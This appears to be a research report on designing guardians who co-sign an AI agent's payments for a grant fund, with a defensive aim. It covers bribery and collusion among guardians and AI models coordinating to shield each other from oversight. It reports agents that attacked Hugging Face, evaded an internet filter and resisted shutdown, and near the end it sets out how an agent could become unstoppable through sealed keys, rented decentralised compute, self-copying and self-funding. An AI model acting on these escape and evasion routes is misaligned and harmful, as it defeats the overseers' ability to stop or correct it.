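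Guardians can also help the operator get round the core rules. Suppose the operator wants $200,000 for its own offices, which the charter forbids. Nobody can amend the charter, but the operator can register a fake clinic, give the agent convincing documents and ask two guardians to sign. It can bribe them with cash or, if it has a say in who becomes a guardian, with another term.

Finally, guardians can collude with the agent against the people the fund is meant to serve. The agent can pay up to $10,000 without a guardian's signature, so it could give a grant to a charity run by a guardian's husband. In return, the guardian could sign larger requests without reading them. Nobody has to propose this deal, because an agent that learns from experience might find that approvals come faster after such grants. The core rules should therefore forbid payments of any size to people or organisations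 connected with a guardian.

Some guardians may be lenient with an agent or operator just to be liked. In a study by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022), participants reported their own performance on a task and could cheat for money. Each had a leader who could check the report. Participants rated leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them more in a later game involving money. A second study found this effect when the cheating benefited both sides, but not when it came at the leader's expense. Operators might similarly prefer guardians who ask few questions, even if no one has agreed to collude.

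### When a supervisor takes bribes

Economists often analyse this problem with a model from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; published 1986). In the model, an owner hires a worker and a supervisor. The owner sees only the worker's output, which depends on effort and on conditions outside the worker's control. When conditions are good, the worker can slack off and claim they were bad. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the true conditions, and can hide that proof but can't forge it.

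If the worker gains $100 when the proof stays hidden, he will pay the supervisor up to $100 to hide it. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much to reveal the proof, or by changing the worker's pay so that he gains less from hiding it. Both are costly, and Tirole concludes that such coalitions can considerably reduce both supervision and communication in an organisation.

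In the fund, the donors are in the owner's position and the guardians are the supervisors. If a guardian discovers that a clinic due to receive $50,000 is a sham, whoever runs the clinic would pay almost $50,000 for the guardian's silence. The fund could offer a $50,000 reward for exposing the sham and be no worse off, since it would otherwise have lost that money to the clinic.

In the model, the reward is safe only because the supervisor can't invent evidence. If the fund paid guardians for every refusal, they would refuse good clinics too. The fund should pay only for evidence that someone else can check, such as a forged licence number.

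A guardian can also take a bribe to stop looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from paying a supervisor to misreport what he found. It shows that the owner can ignore bribes to stop looking when looking takes little effort and is likely to turn something up. A guardian who takes money to leave the approval app closed for a day never signs anything false, so this kind of bribery is harder to prove.

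*On Collusion* (Buterin, 2019) considers groups of voters rather than a single supervisor. A rule that works when people decide separately can fail once they make deals. One of Buterin's examples is Bihu, a Chinese website that rewarded people for popular posts and gave more voting power to users who held more of its currency. Users could vote for their own posts, the rich could outvote everyone else, and anyone could buy votes.

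Majority rule is especially vulnerable. Suppose any two of three people can decide how all three divide a prize. If Ann and Bob take half each, Carol can offer Ann two-thirds to switch sides. Bob can then offer Carol half. This can continue indefinitely because the person left out can always propose a deal that two people prefer.

A briber can exploit this under the fund's 2-of-3 rule. If one guardian demands too much for a signature, the briber can go to another, so competition pushes the price down to the least a guardian would accept.

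*I'm Shocked, Shocked To Find Collusion Going On* (2018) quotes an essay by Buterin that calls the assumption that participants decide separately the "uncoordinated choice model". The earlier estimate that three guardians let through 35.2% of harmful payments depended on that assumption. If two guardians have agreed to sign a harmful payment, it will go through unless the third steps in.

### What would it cost to buy the guardians?

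Suppose the forbidden payment is worth $200,000 to whoever arranges it. Each guardian who takes part faces a $150,000 penalty and a 50% chance of detection. A guardian who cares only about money would want at least:

0.5 × $150,000 = $75,000

Two signatures would therefore cost $150,000, leaving the briber $50,000 ahead. But the payment has to wait 24 hours, and the third guardian can pause it. Bribing that guardian too would bring the total to $225,000, more than the payment is worth. The real price would probably be even higher, because a briber who needs all three guardians can't turn to a different one when one asks for more money.

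This protection is fragile, as the next table shows:

| Penalty and chance of detection | Price of one guardian | Price of two | Price of three | Does a $200,000 payment cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000, 50% | $75,000 | $150,000 | $225,000 | Two, but not three |
| $150,000, 25% | $37,500 | $75,000 | $112,500 | Yes |
| $30,000, 50% | $15,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 | Yes |
| $300,000, 50% | $150,000 | $300,000 | $450,000 | No |

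Even in the first row, collusion becomes profitable if the chance of detection falls below about 44%. The $30,000 row could apply to a guardian who faces a nominal penalty of $150,000 but has only $30,000 to lose.

The briber might also gamble that the third guardian won't look. Let q be the chance that the third guardian notices the payment and stops it. Assume that the briber then gets nothing and both bribed guardians are certain to pay the penalty. On average, the three conspirators together gain:

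(1 − q) × $50,000 − q × $300,000 = $50,000 − $350,000q

This is positive when q is below one in seven, or about 14.3%. If the third guardian catches 60% of harmful payments, as assumed earlier, the conspirators would lose $160,000 on average. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Against a guardian with that refusal rate, the conspirators would gain $2,400 on average. If the rate fell to 5%, as it did among testers who had already seen 50 requests, they would gain $32,500.

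Even if a challenged payment stays on hold for the full 72 hours, as proposed earlier, two corrupt guardians can wait it out. So during the hold, the third guardian needs to be able to reach someone with the power to cancel the payment, such as a court or an arbitrator named in the charter.

But the calculation leaves out how hard it is to find willing partners. *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a problem of selection and trust. A cheat needs a partner who is dishonest enough to join in but won't betray him. If each guardian had a 30% chance of reporting an offer, a briber would have a 49% chance of approaching two without being reported, and a 34% chance of approaching all three.

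Fraudsters often find partners anyway. Andrighetto and colleagues cite an analysis by the accounting firm KPMG in which 62% of 750 fraudsters had colluded with others. That figure covers only people who were caught, so it may overstate how common collusion is if colluders are easier to catch than people who act alone.

### Do two officials take fewer bribes than one?

Requiring two officials to agree should reduce bribery if they decide independently. Anti-corruption guides widely recommend this "four-eyes principle". In a student paper that extends Tirole's model, Xiong finds that adding a second supervisor alongside the first always benefits the owner, provided the owner sets everyone's pay to prevent collusion.

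*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora 2011) tested the principle with 192 participants in Munich and found the opposite. In each of ten rounds, a participant playing a briber had 12 units of money and could send some to an official. The experimenter tripled the amount sent. An official who accepted could then keep the money and do nothing, or do the briber a favour. The favour gave the briber 16 units but cost the official 4 and "the public" 24. The public was represented by other participants in some sessions and by a donation to Doctors without Borders in others.

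In some versions, two officials decided together and each had a veto. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could chat for a minute, and if the chat didn't settle it, the honest choice took effect.

A lone official completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Two officials completed 47% when each received the full bribe and 42% when they split it.

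The extra corruption came from cases where the officials disagreed at first. If their first choices had been final, corrupt deals would have succeeded about 24% of the time with full bribes and 22% with split ones, slightly less often than with one official. But officials who disagreed at first later completed the deal 73% of the time with full bribes and 53% with split ones, even though the honest official could have vetoed it.

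The chat messages suggest why. Schikora divided them into 132 statements, of which 56% were about how to earn more from the briber and only 12% mentioned the harm to others. When someone did mention the harm, an argument for cooperating with the briber usually followed, and 82% of those cases ended in a corrupt deal.

Guardians may be harder to corrupt than these participants, who earned about €14 on average and risked no large penalty. The instructions also avoided words such as "bribe", and the same people played together for all ten rounds, so they had time to build trust.

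Other experiments point in both directions:

| Experiment | Who had to agree | Could they talk? | Effect on corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schikora | Two officials | Yes, if they disagreed | Increased |
| Bühren and colleagues | Three people on each side | Yes | Increased |
| Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch | Two bribers | No | None in a single round, reduced in repeated rounds |

*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared groups with individuals in China and Germany. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the second person on the briber's side, so it is less relevant to guardians, who would be receiving the bribes. Players in that game also faced a 0.3% chance of detection, and those detected were removed from the experiment.

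Horten (2018) noticed in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* that participants could talk to each other in the experiments with discouraging results. Her own experiment had 177 participants in groups of one firm and two officials. A bribe succeeded only if both officials accepted it. In one version the officials could chat for 30 seconds first, and in the other they couldn't communicate.

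Talking barely changed how often each official accepted a bribe, from 50% without the chat to 52% with it. But the share of bribes that both officials accepted rose from 25%, the rate expected if they decided independently, to 41%, so the chat seems to have helped them coordinate.

This is a student project that paid participants in snacks, and the harm to society was the experimenter tearing up blank paper. I would not rely on the exact percentages, but the pattern fits Schikora's finding that the damage happened after officials compared their choices.

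*How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* (Fan, Ying and colleagues, 2019) found that requiring two officials reduced corruption, because bribers were less certain of success. But the benefit disappeared when go-betweens knew the lowest bribe an official would take. In the fund, an operator who has worked with the guardians for years could be such a go-between.

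Sharing a decision may also make people feel less responsible for it. *Easier Together* (2024) used games with the same payoffs to compare taking a bribe, which needs a partner, with embezzling money alone. People were more willing to take the bribe than to embezzle, which the study attributes to deciding jointly.

All of these experiments involved people. An AI guardian wouldn't necessarily respond to money, blame or conversation in the same way.

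### AI guardians that share a model

AI guardians can fail together without colluding. If all three run on the same model, read the same request and always reach the same answer, they are effectively one guardian. With the error rates assumed earlier, the 2-of-3 rule would then miss 40% of harm instead of 35.2%, and refuse 10% of good payments instead of 2.8%.

The power to pause loses more of its effect. Pauses could cut missed harm to 6.4% with independent guardians, but three identical guardians never disagree, so missed harm stays at 40%. If the guardians acted as one half the time and independently the rest, it would be 23.2%.

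Real copies of a model don't always give the same answer, especially if they have different instructions or information. But buying from three suppliers doesn't guarantee that the answers will differ much, because all three products may use the same model. The fund should ask each supplier which model it uses and require notice before a change. Even models from different companies may share blind spots if they were trained on similar text. The fake requests suggested earlier for human guardians would reveal these shared blind spots too.

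Researchers also reported in 2025 and 2026 that AI models sometimes coordinate with one another in tests or shield one another from oversight. AI guardians should therefore communicate only through the enforcement point, where people can read their messages, and at least one of the three guardians should be human.

An AI guardian has no money to lose, so any penalty has to fall on whoever runs it. If one company runs all three guardians, a briber has to corrupt only that company, which would cost $75,000 instead of $225,000 if the penalty is the same. Bribing an employee who can change the guardians' instructions might cost even less.

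### Keeping the guardians apart

Horten's results suggest that guardians should decide without talking to each other. The fund could also hide the guardians' identities from one another, so that a corrupt guardian wouldn't know whom to approach. But the law firm that proposes new guardians would know their names, and the operator might too, so either could act as a go-between.

Secrecy also makes honest cooperation harder, because a guardian who pauses a payment needs to explain the problem to the others. The enforcement point could forward the guardian's written explanation under a number instead of a name and keep a copy for the donors' auditor. Guardians could then warn each other but not negotiate in private.

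Rotation gives guardians less time to build relationships. KPMG found that fraudsters who colluded had usually worked at the company longer than those who acted alone. Andrighetto and colleagues caution that such figures don't show how common long service is among honest employees. Rotation also brings in guardians who know less about the clinics. The fund could give each guardian a three-year term and replace one a year, so two experienced guardians always remain.

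Random selection makes it harder to know whom to bribe. Suppose the fund has nine guardians and draws three for each payment. A briber who has already bought three of the nine will find at least two of them on the panel 22.6% of the time (19 of the 84 possible panels). To be certain of two signatures, the briber would have to buy eight guardians in advance, at a cost of $600,000.

If the briber can wait until the guardians are drawn, the price falls back to $150,000 for two guardians, or $225,000 for all three. The names should therefore stay secret, although a corrupt guardian could still tell the briber that he had been chosen. The time allowed for signing should also be short, so that the briber has less time to make offers.

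The same panel should handle every version of a request, so that the agent can't withdraw it and resubmit it in the hope of a friendlier panel. If a briber has already bought three of the nine guardians, three draws would give the briber a better than even chance of at least one panel with two of them on it.

### Deposits, rewards and public logs

A penalty deters a guardian only if the fund can collect it. Each guardian could deposit $150,000 with an independent institution and lose it if they colluded. If that money could earn 5% a year elsewhere, tying it up would cost each guardian $7,500 a year. Compensating all three would cost the fund $22,500 a year, or 2.25% of its $1,000,000.

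That is expensive for a small charity. Lowering the maximum payment would be cheaper. If no payment could exceed $100,000, a deposit of $70,000 per guardian would be enough at the same chance of detection, because bribing three guardians would cost $105,000. This works only if each payment carries its own risk of detection. Otherwise, the conspirators could make several smaller payments at the same risk as one.

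Guardians should lose their deposits only for proven collusion, not for honest mistakes, or they would refuse anything that looked risky. The operator shouldn't decide when a guardian loses its deposit, because it could then threaten guardians who said no. It also shouldn't lend guardians the money for their deposits, since they have less to fear from losing the operator's money than their own.

A reward for reporting can make collusion more expensive even when outside detection is weak. In the earlier case with a 25% chance of detection, each guardian cost only $37,500. If the fund pays $100,000 to the first guardian who proves that someone is plotting, and exempts that guardian from the penalty, a guardian who stays in the plot gives up the reward and still risks the penalty. Each guardian would therefore want $137,500. Two would cost $275,000, more than the $200,000 payment is worth.

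The reward should be smaller than the deposit that a convicted guardian loses. Otherwise, two guardians could stage a plot, have one report the other and split the profit. With a $150,000 deposit and a $100,000 reward, staging a plot would lose them $50,000 between them.

People may still keep quiet. *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026) describes an experiment that imitates two common reasons for this by making the person who monitors bribery pay to report it and giving a report only a 50% chance of leading to a fine. The fund could pay the legal costs of a guardian who reports, but it can't promise that a court will believe the guardian. Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* discusses leniency and the four-eyes principle among anti-corruption measures that critics have called costly, ineffective or even counterproductive.

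A public log of every guardian's decisions would help donors spot suspicious patterns, but it could also help a briber find a willing guardian. Andrighetto and colleagues studied 378 students in Rome to test how information affects cheating. In each of 30 rounds, a student could take a safe 2 units or join a partner in a dice game. Each partner rolled a die in private and reported a number. If the numbers matched, both earned that number of units. But the second player could report one less than the first and take both amounts.

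Two honest players could expect only 1.07 units each, so joining made sense only for people who planned to lie and trusted their partner not to betray them. Students chose to join 94% of the time when everyone could see the whole group's reports from the previous round, compared with 82% to 84% when they saw only their own partner's last report. Betrayal was also least common when everyone's reports were public. By chance, the group with public reports included more people with experience of such experiments and had lied more in an earlier task, but the result held when the researchers accounted for these differences.

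A log that shows which guardians signed can also help a briber, who can check that a guardian kept the bargain before paying. Elections use secret ballots partly to prevent this. The fund could publish each decision and the reasons for it immediately, but give the names only to the auditor and publish them a year later. A bribed guardian could still show the briber a copy of the signature, so the delay would only make proof less convenient.

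The auditor can't identify collusion from the votes alone. Buterin (2020) points out in *Coordination, good and bad* that colluders often act just as independent people would, so it makes more sense to examine their incentives. Two guardians who approve a sham clinic may be corrupt, or they may be tired. The auditor should check whether either has ties to the clinic, and compare their record on real payments with their results on the fake requests. A tired guardian will probably miss problems in both. One who catches nearly every fake but signs for the same sham clinic three times deserves a closer look.

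## Who should the guardians be, and who answers for their decisions?

The calculations so far have treated the fund's three guardians as interchangeable. In practice, one might be an old colleague of the operator who is available at midnight but reluctant to refuse requests, while another might be an insurer with a reason to refuse almost all of them.

### Seven kinds of guardian

The table compares the most likely candidates for the fund. The ratings are judgements, because no studies seem to compare kinds of guardians on working AI agents.

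| Candidate | Knows most about | Can respond within | Independence from the operator | What it loses by a bad decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend or colleague | The operator's intentions | Minutes, if awake | Low | A friendship |
| Professional custodian | Payments and fraud | Minutes, day or night | Medium, as the operator is a customer | A client, perhaps a licence |
| Insurer or underwriter | Past losses | Hours or days | Fairly high | The money it pays in claims |
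| Auditor | Financial records | Weeks | Medium, as the client pays | Reputation, and sometimes a lawsuit |
| Non-profit body | The clinics | Days | Depends on its donors | Reputation |
| Regulator | The law | Weeks or months | High | Public confidence |
| Another AI system | Whatever documents it receives | Seconds | Depends on who runs it | Nothing, though its supplier may lose a customer |

Friends make good guardians for a personal wallet because they are loyal to its owner. The fund's donors need a guardian who will resist the operator, so loyalty to the operator is a drawback.

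An insurer is the only candidate that loses its own money when a payment goes wrong, but it gains nothing from a good one. With the values used earlier, a grant with a 5% chance of being harmful has an expected value to the fund of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7. An insurer that charges a flat annual premium and covers the whole loss would refuse this grant, because it would expect to lose 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 by approving it.

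Charging a premium for each payment would help. Hua and colleagues describe a premium as the expected loss plus an extra amount for costs, capital and profit. If the insurer charged 3 for this grant, it would expect to make 0.5. The fund would expect 9.5 − 3 = 6.5, slightly less than before, but it could never lose more than the premium.

An insurer still cares only about the losses its policy covers. One that insures against sham clinics has no reason to worry about a real clinic that closes for lack of a grant. Insurers also have a reason to dispute claims, so Hua and colleagues' standard allows for a separate arbiter.

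An auditor who co-signs payments would later have to audit their own decisions, which professional independence rules generally forbid. Giving the auditor only the power to pause, as suggested earlier, avoids most of this problem. A regulator is harder to pressure than any other candidate, but is unlikely to read every $60,000 grant application.

Software may judge some requests better than people do, as Anthropic's automated checker did. But an AI guardian is only as independent as whoever supplies it.

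The fund could pick a health charity that knows the district, an insurer that charges per payment, and a custodian with staff on duty at night. But if the insurer and the custodian just trust the charity on medical questions, the fund has only one guardian for those questions.

### Who appoints, pays and removes them?

Suppose the operator can dismiss a guardian at any time and choose the replacement. Every guardian is honest and misses 40% of harmful payments, as before. The operator can then get a harmful payment approved without bribing anyone, by replacing each guardian who refuses until two have signed. On average, this takes five guardians (2 ÷ 0.4).

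A limit of one replacement every 90 days would usually make this take months instead of an afternoon. Guardians might still approve payments just to keep the job. The charter could therefore let the law firm that proposes new guardians remove a guardian only for listed reasons, such as hiding a tie to a clinic or missing two monthly tests. The list should never include how a guardian voted on a payment.

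*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper on economies of AI agents, proposes placing overseers and the agents they oversee in separate institutions to prevent capture. This separation helps less if one institution pays the other.

The best evidence on this point comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass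 a reading above the limit, and their factories polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule alone. The fund could adopt all of the changes. The law firm would appoint guardians from a list and pay them a fixed fee from a reserve that the donors set aside at the start. The fake requests described earlier would serve as the repeat measurements. Three guardians at $6,000 each would cost 1.8% of the fund per year. Paying for each signature would be a mistake, because guardians would lose money by refusing to sign.

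### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Under the article, they should also stay aware of automation bias.

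Article 14 adds a form of co-signature for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Requiring separate checks is sensible, given the evidence on nurses' double checks. But the rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

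Article 14 doesn't require either of the two people to be a third party. According to the Act's preamble, both may come from the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are:

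- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include remote biometric identification, hiring and credit scoring;
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts.

A private fund that makes grants to clinics doesn't seem to be on the list, so it could probably operate without any of this.

### Who pays for a guardian's mistake?

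Courts don't appear to have decided a case about the guardian of an AI agent. The most similar legal role is the trust protector, whose consent a trustee needs for some decisions.

The Uniform Directed Trust Act (2017), a model law that more than a dozen US states have adopted, generally gives people with such powers the same duties as a trustee in a similar position. A protector whose approval is needed for payments must therefore act loyally and carefully, and can be liable for losses if they don't. The trust deed can relax these duties, within limits.

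Judges have disagreed about what a protector's consent is for. In 2021, a Bermuda court decided in the X Trusts case that protectors should check only whether the trustee's decision was one a reasonable trustee could make. In the same year, a Jersey court ruled in the Piedmont and Riviera cases that a protector must decide independently and may refuse even a reasonable proposal. Guardians would make fewer false vetoes under the Bermuda standard but miss fewer harms under the Jersey one. The fund's charter should specify which standard its guardians must apply.

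An AI agent is not legally a trustee, so whether any of this applies depends on how the fund's lawyers set it up. Like guardians, banks release or hold other people's payments, and two English cases about banks suggest how a court might think about guardians.

In *Singularis v Daiwa* (2019), a stockbroking firm had paid out about $204 million of a company's money on the instructions of a director who was stealing it, despite obvious signs of fraud. The UK Supreme Court upheld an order that the firm compensate the company, less 25% for the company's own fault. A guardian who carelessly approves an obviously fraudulent payment may be similarly liable, particularly if the guardian has a contract with the fund.

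In *Shah v HSBC* (2012), a customer claimed more than $300 million in losses because the bank had delayed his transfers on suspicion of money laundering. He lost because the bank proved that its suspicion was genuine. But the law against money laundering had required HSBC to act on its suspicion. A guardian who pauses an agent by mistake has no such law to rely on, so the charter would have to provide the protection.

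A clinic that loses a grant would probably have the weakest claim. It has no contract with the guardians, and English courts rarely award damages for purely financial losses unless the parties have a contract or some similar relationship. The European Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025, so European countries mostly settle these questions under their own ordinary law.

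So that guardians aren't too cautious, the charter could cover the cost of their honest mistakes, whether in approving or refusing, but hold them personally liable for decisions made in bad faith.

Chaffer and colleagues propose compulsory insurance for AI agents, a new type of limited-liability legal entity for them, and a decentralised system for settling disputes. The insurance and the legal entity would give a clinic harmed by an agent someone with money to claim against, though limited liability would still cap what it could recover beyond the insurance.

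Appeals are difficult because the fund's payment requests and pauses expire within days, while a court may need months. The charter could name an arbitrator who decides within two days. An arbitrator who could approve payments would become another guardian, so letting the arbitrator send a refused payment to the standby guardians would be safer. The arbitrator should do this only if the refusal broke the charter. Otherwise, the operator could use appeals to look for guardians more likely to approve its payments.

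### Outsiders inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving a team of outside "embedded evaluators" continuing access much like an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training methods produced AI that behaved as intended. That month, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the commitment was "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

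A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the first team had started. It came from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Among other conditions, Anthropic requires that evaluators own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, but may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few predefined categories. METR can then tell the public whether it thinks the removals were justified. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's other researchers, including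 those who work with Anthropic on other projects, cannot see the team's work.

Other evaluators have less independence than METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. CNA also reports that both companies at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that experts worry because the companies choose their own reviewers. Letting companies choose their reviewers was also part of the arrangement that went wrong in Gujarat.

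OpenAI's programme began in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

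Critics think this falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026, republished by Head Topics) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors' access is narrow, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme doesn't give them the employee-level access Altman promised.

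The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers more companies but commits them to less. Each company agrees to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and a committee of independent directors that makes sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the accord's text.

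The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also sets no common test and names no government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

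### Did any outsider gain the power to stop anything?

None of these announcements or reports describes an outsider who can pause a training run, block a release or stop an agent. The evaluators are closest to the auditor among the roles compared at the start, though METR's team sees far more than most auditors and can publish what it finds. Customers, directors or a court might act on a damning report, but that would take time.

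Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. US bank regulators can also order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, a relevant power that the comparison leaves out. Clubic notes that Anthropic itself calls the parallel imperfect.

METR's team of evaluators can read internal documents and question staff, but no decision requires its approval, whereas the fund's guardians can refuse a payment but may know only what is in the agent's summary.

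The pauses in AI development in 2026 were the developers' own decisions. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

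OpenAI ordered a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI therefore decided both the scope of the pause and when it would end. A developer with this control can act quickly because it doesn't have to convince anyone else, but it can also restart early if a competitor gets ahead.

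Some proposals would give an outsider veto power. The furthest-reaching is in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026. The Decoder reports that it calls for compulsory tests by qualified third parties in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. Using the results, a government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aircraft must pass inspection before they fly.

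In November, Amodei suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that legislation should also require embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI may improve itself. The US government has so far only arranged to review powerful models before release. Trump signed an order in 2026 that set a 30-day review period, after industry objected to the 90 days in an earlier draft. PPC Land describes the aim as giving the government "visibility", which is less than a right to refuse release.

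A court might act sooner than a new agency. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If a judge orders OpenAI to stop something, it will be under powers that courts had before the pledges.

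## Can guardians stop an agent that holds its own keys and money?

A judge can order OpenAI to stop an agent because OpenAI has an address and controls the computers the agent runs on. The fund's guardians can stop an agent only at the enforcement point, which an agent with its own account could bypass.

Hetzscholdt (2026) reports in *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032* that some tested models have resisted shutdown. In 2026, agents also reached systems outside their permitted scope. In the *Hyperdimensional* essay *On the loose*, Dean Ball (2026) calls the agents that attacked Hugging Face "rogue" but not "sovereign". They were still running on OpenAI's computers and had made no copies of themselves, so someone could have shut them down. A sovereign agent could not be stopped by a shutdown in any one place.

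### What puts an agent out of reach?

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent by four properties. It works without live supervision, pays its own way, can move or copy itself between computers, and changes its methods when conditions change. They expect agents to acquire these properties in stages:

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
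|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks using its sponsor's accounts and computers | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its passwords |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money and earn enough to cover its costs | The company hosting it closes its account |
| 3. Replicating | Rent new computers and copy itself onto them | People remove copies faster than it makes them |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also rewrite its own tools and tactics when something blocks it | No single organisation acting alone |

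Giving an agent a cryptocurrency wallet does little to make it independent of its operator. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, the operator can still shut down the model or the servers the agent depends on.

The agent would also need a key that its operator can't copy. It can create one inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's administrator can't read or alter. Only the agent can then sign with that key. The machine's owner can still switch it off, so the agent needs somewhere else to run. It can rent computing power through networks such as Akash and io.net, where anyone can be a supplier, and others, such as Phala, add sealed hardware. The agent would need a model that anyone can download, because a company that sells access to a model can close the agent's account.

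In *Sovereign Agents* (2026), Hu and Rong argue that the infrastructure an agent runs on can make the agent hard to override. Their later paper, *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (2026), separates six layers: the model, its training, the computers, the software that turns the model into an agent, the agent's identity, and its ownership. Partial gaps in control at several layers can add up to a system that no single party can stop, even if the agent does not escape control at every layer.

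### How much money would it need?

At Level 2, an agent's expected income has to cover its model use, tools, hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite one AI company's figure of about $1 an hour to run its model, or $168 a week. They also cite a developer who says his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Together, these figures would leave about $32 a week for the other expenses. But they describe different systems and neither comes from an independent source, so they show only that breaking even is conceivable.

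An agent that already manages money may not need to earn any to keep itself running. At $1 an hour, a year of computing costs $8,760. A single $10,000 payment, which the fund's agent can make without a co-signature, would keep a copy of it running for almost 14 months. The whole fund would keep one running for 114 years. The operator should therefore pay the agent's computing bills directly, and the enforcement point should require the guardians to co-sign any payment to a computing supplier, however small.

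Copying makes an agent harder to stop but more expensive to run. Suppose there are 100 copies, and each starts a new one every ten days on average. If investigators remove 20% of the copies each day, the total shrinks by about 10% a day, leaving four after a month. If they remove 5% a day, there will be more than 430 copies after a month, together costing over $10,000 a day to run.

How easily the copies can be stopped also depends on how they hold their money. Qu and colleagues describe one arrangement in which all copies share a wallet with the developer, who can hinder them by withdrawing the money. In another, each copy has its own wallet and the developer cannot control any of them. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer shared wallets at first, because developers can profit from them. A shared wallet would also give guardians one place to require their signatures.

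### How close are existing agents?

Qu and colleagues say that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, but that most of the technology for one does. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) classifies projects that combine AI agents with blockchains and finds few whose agents both act alone and fund themselves.

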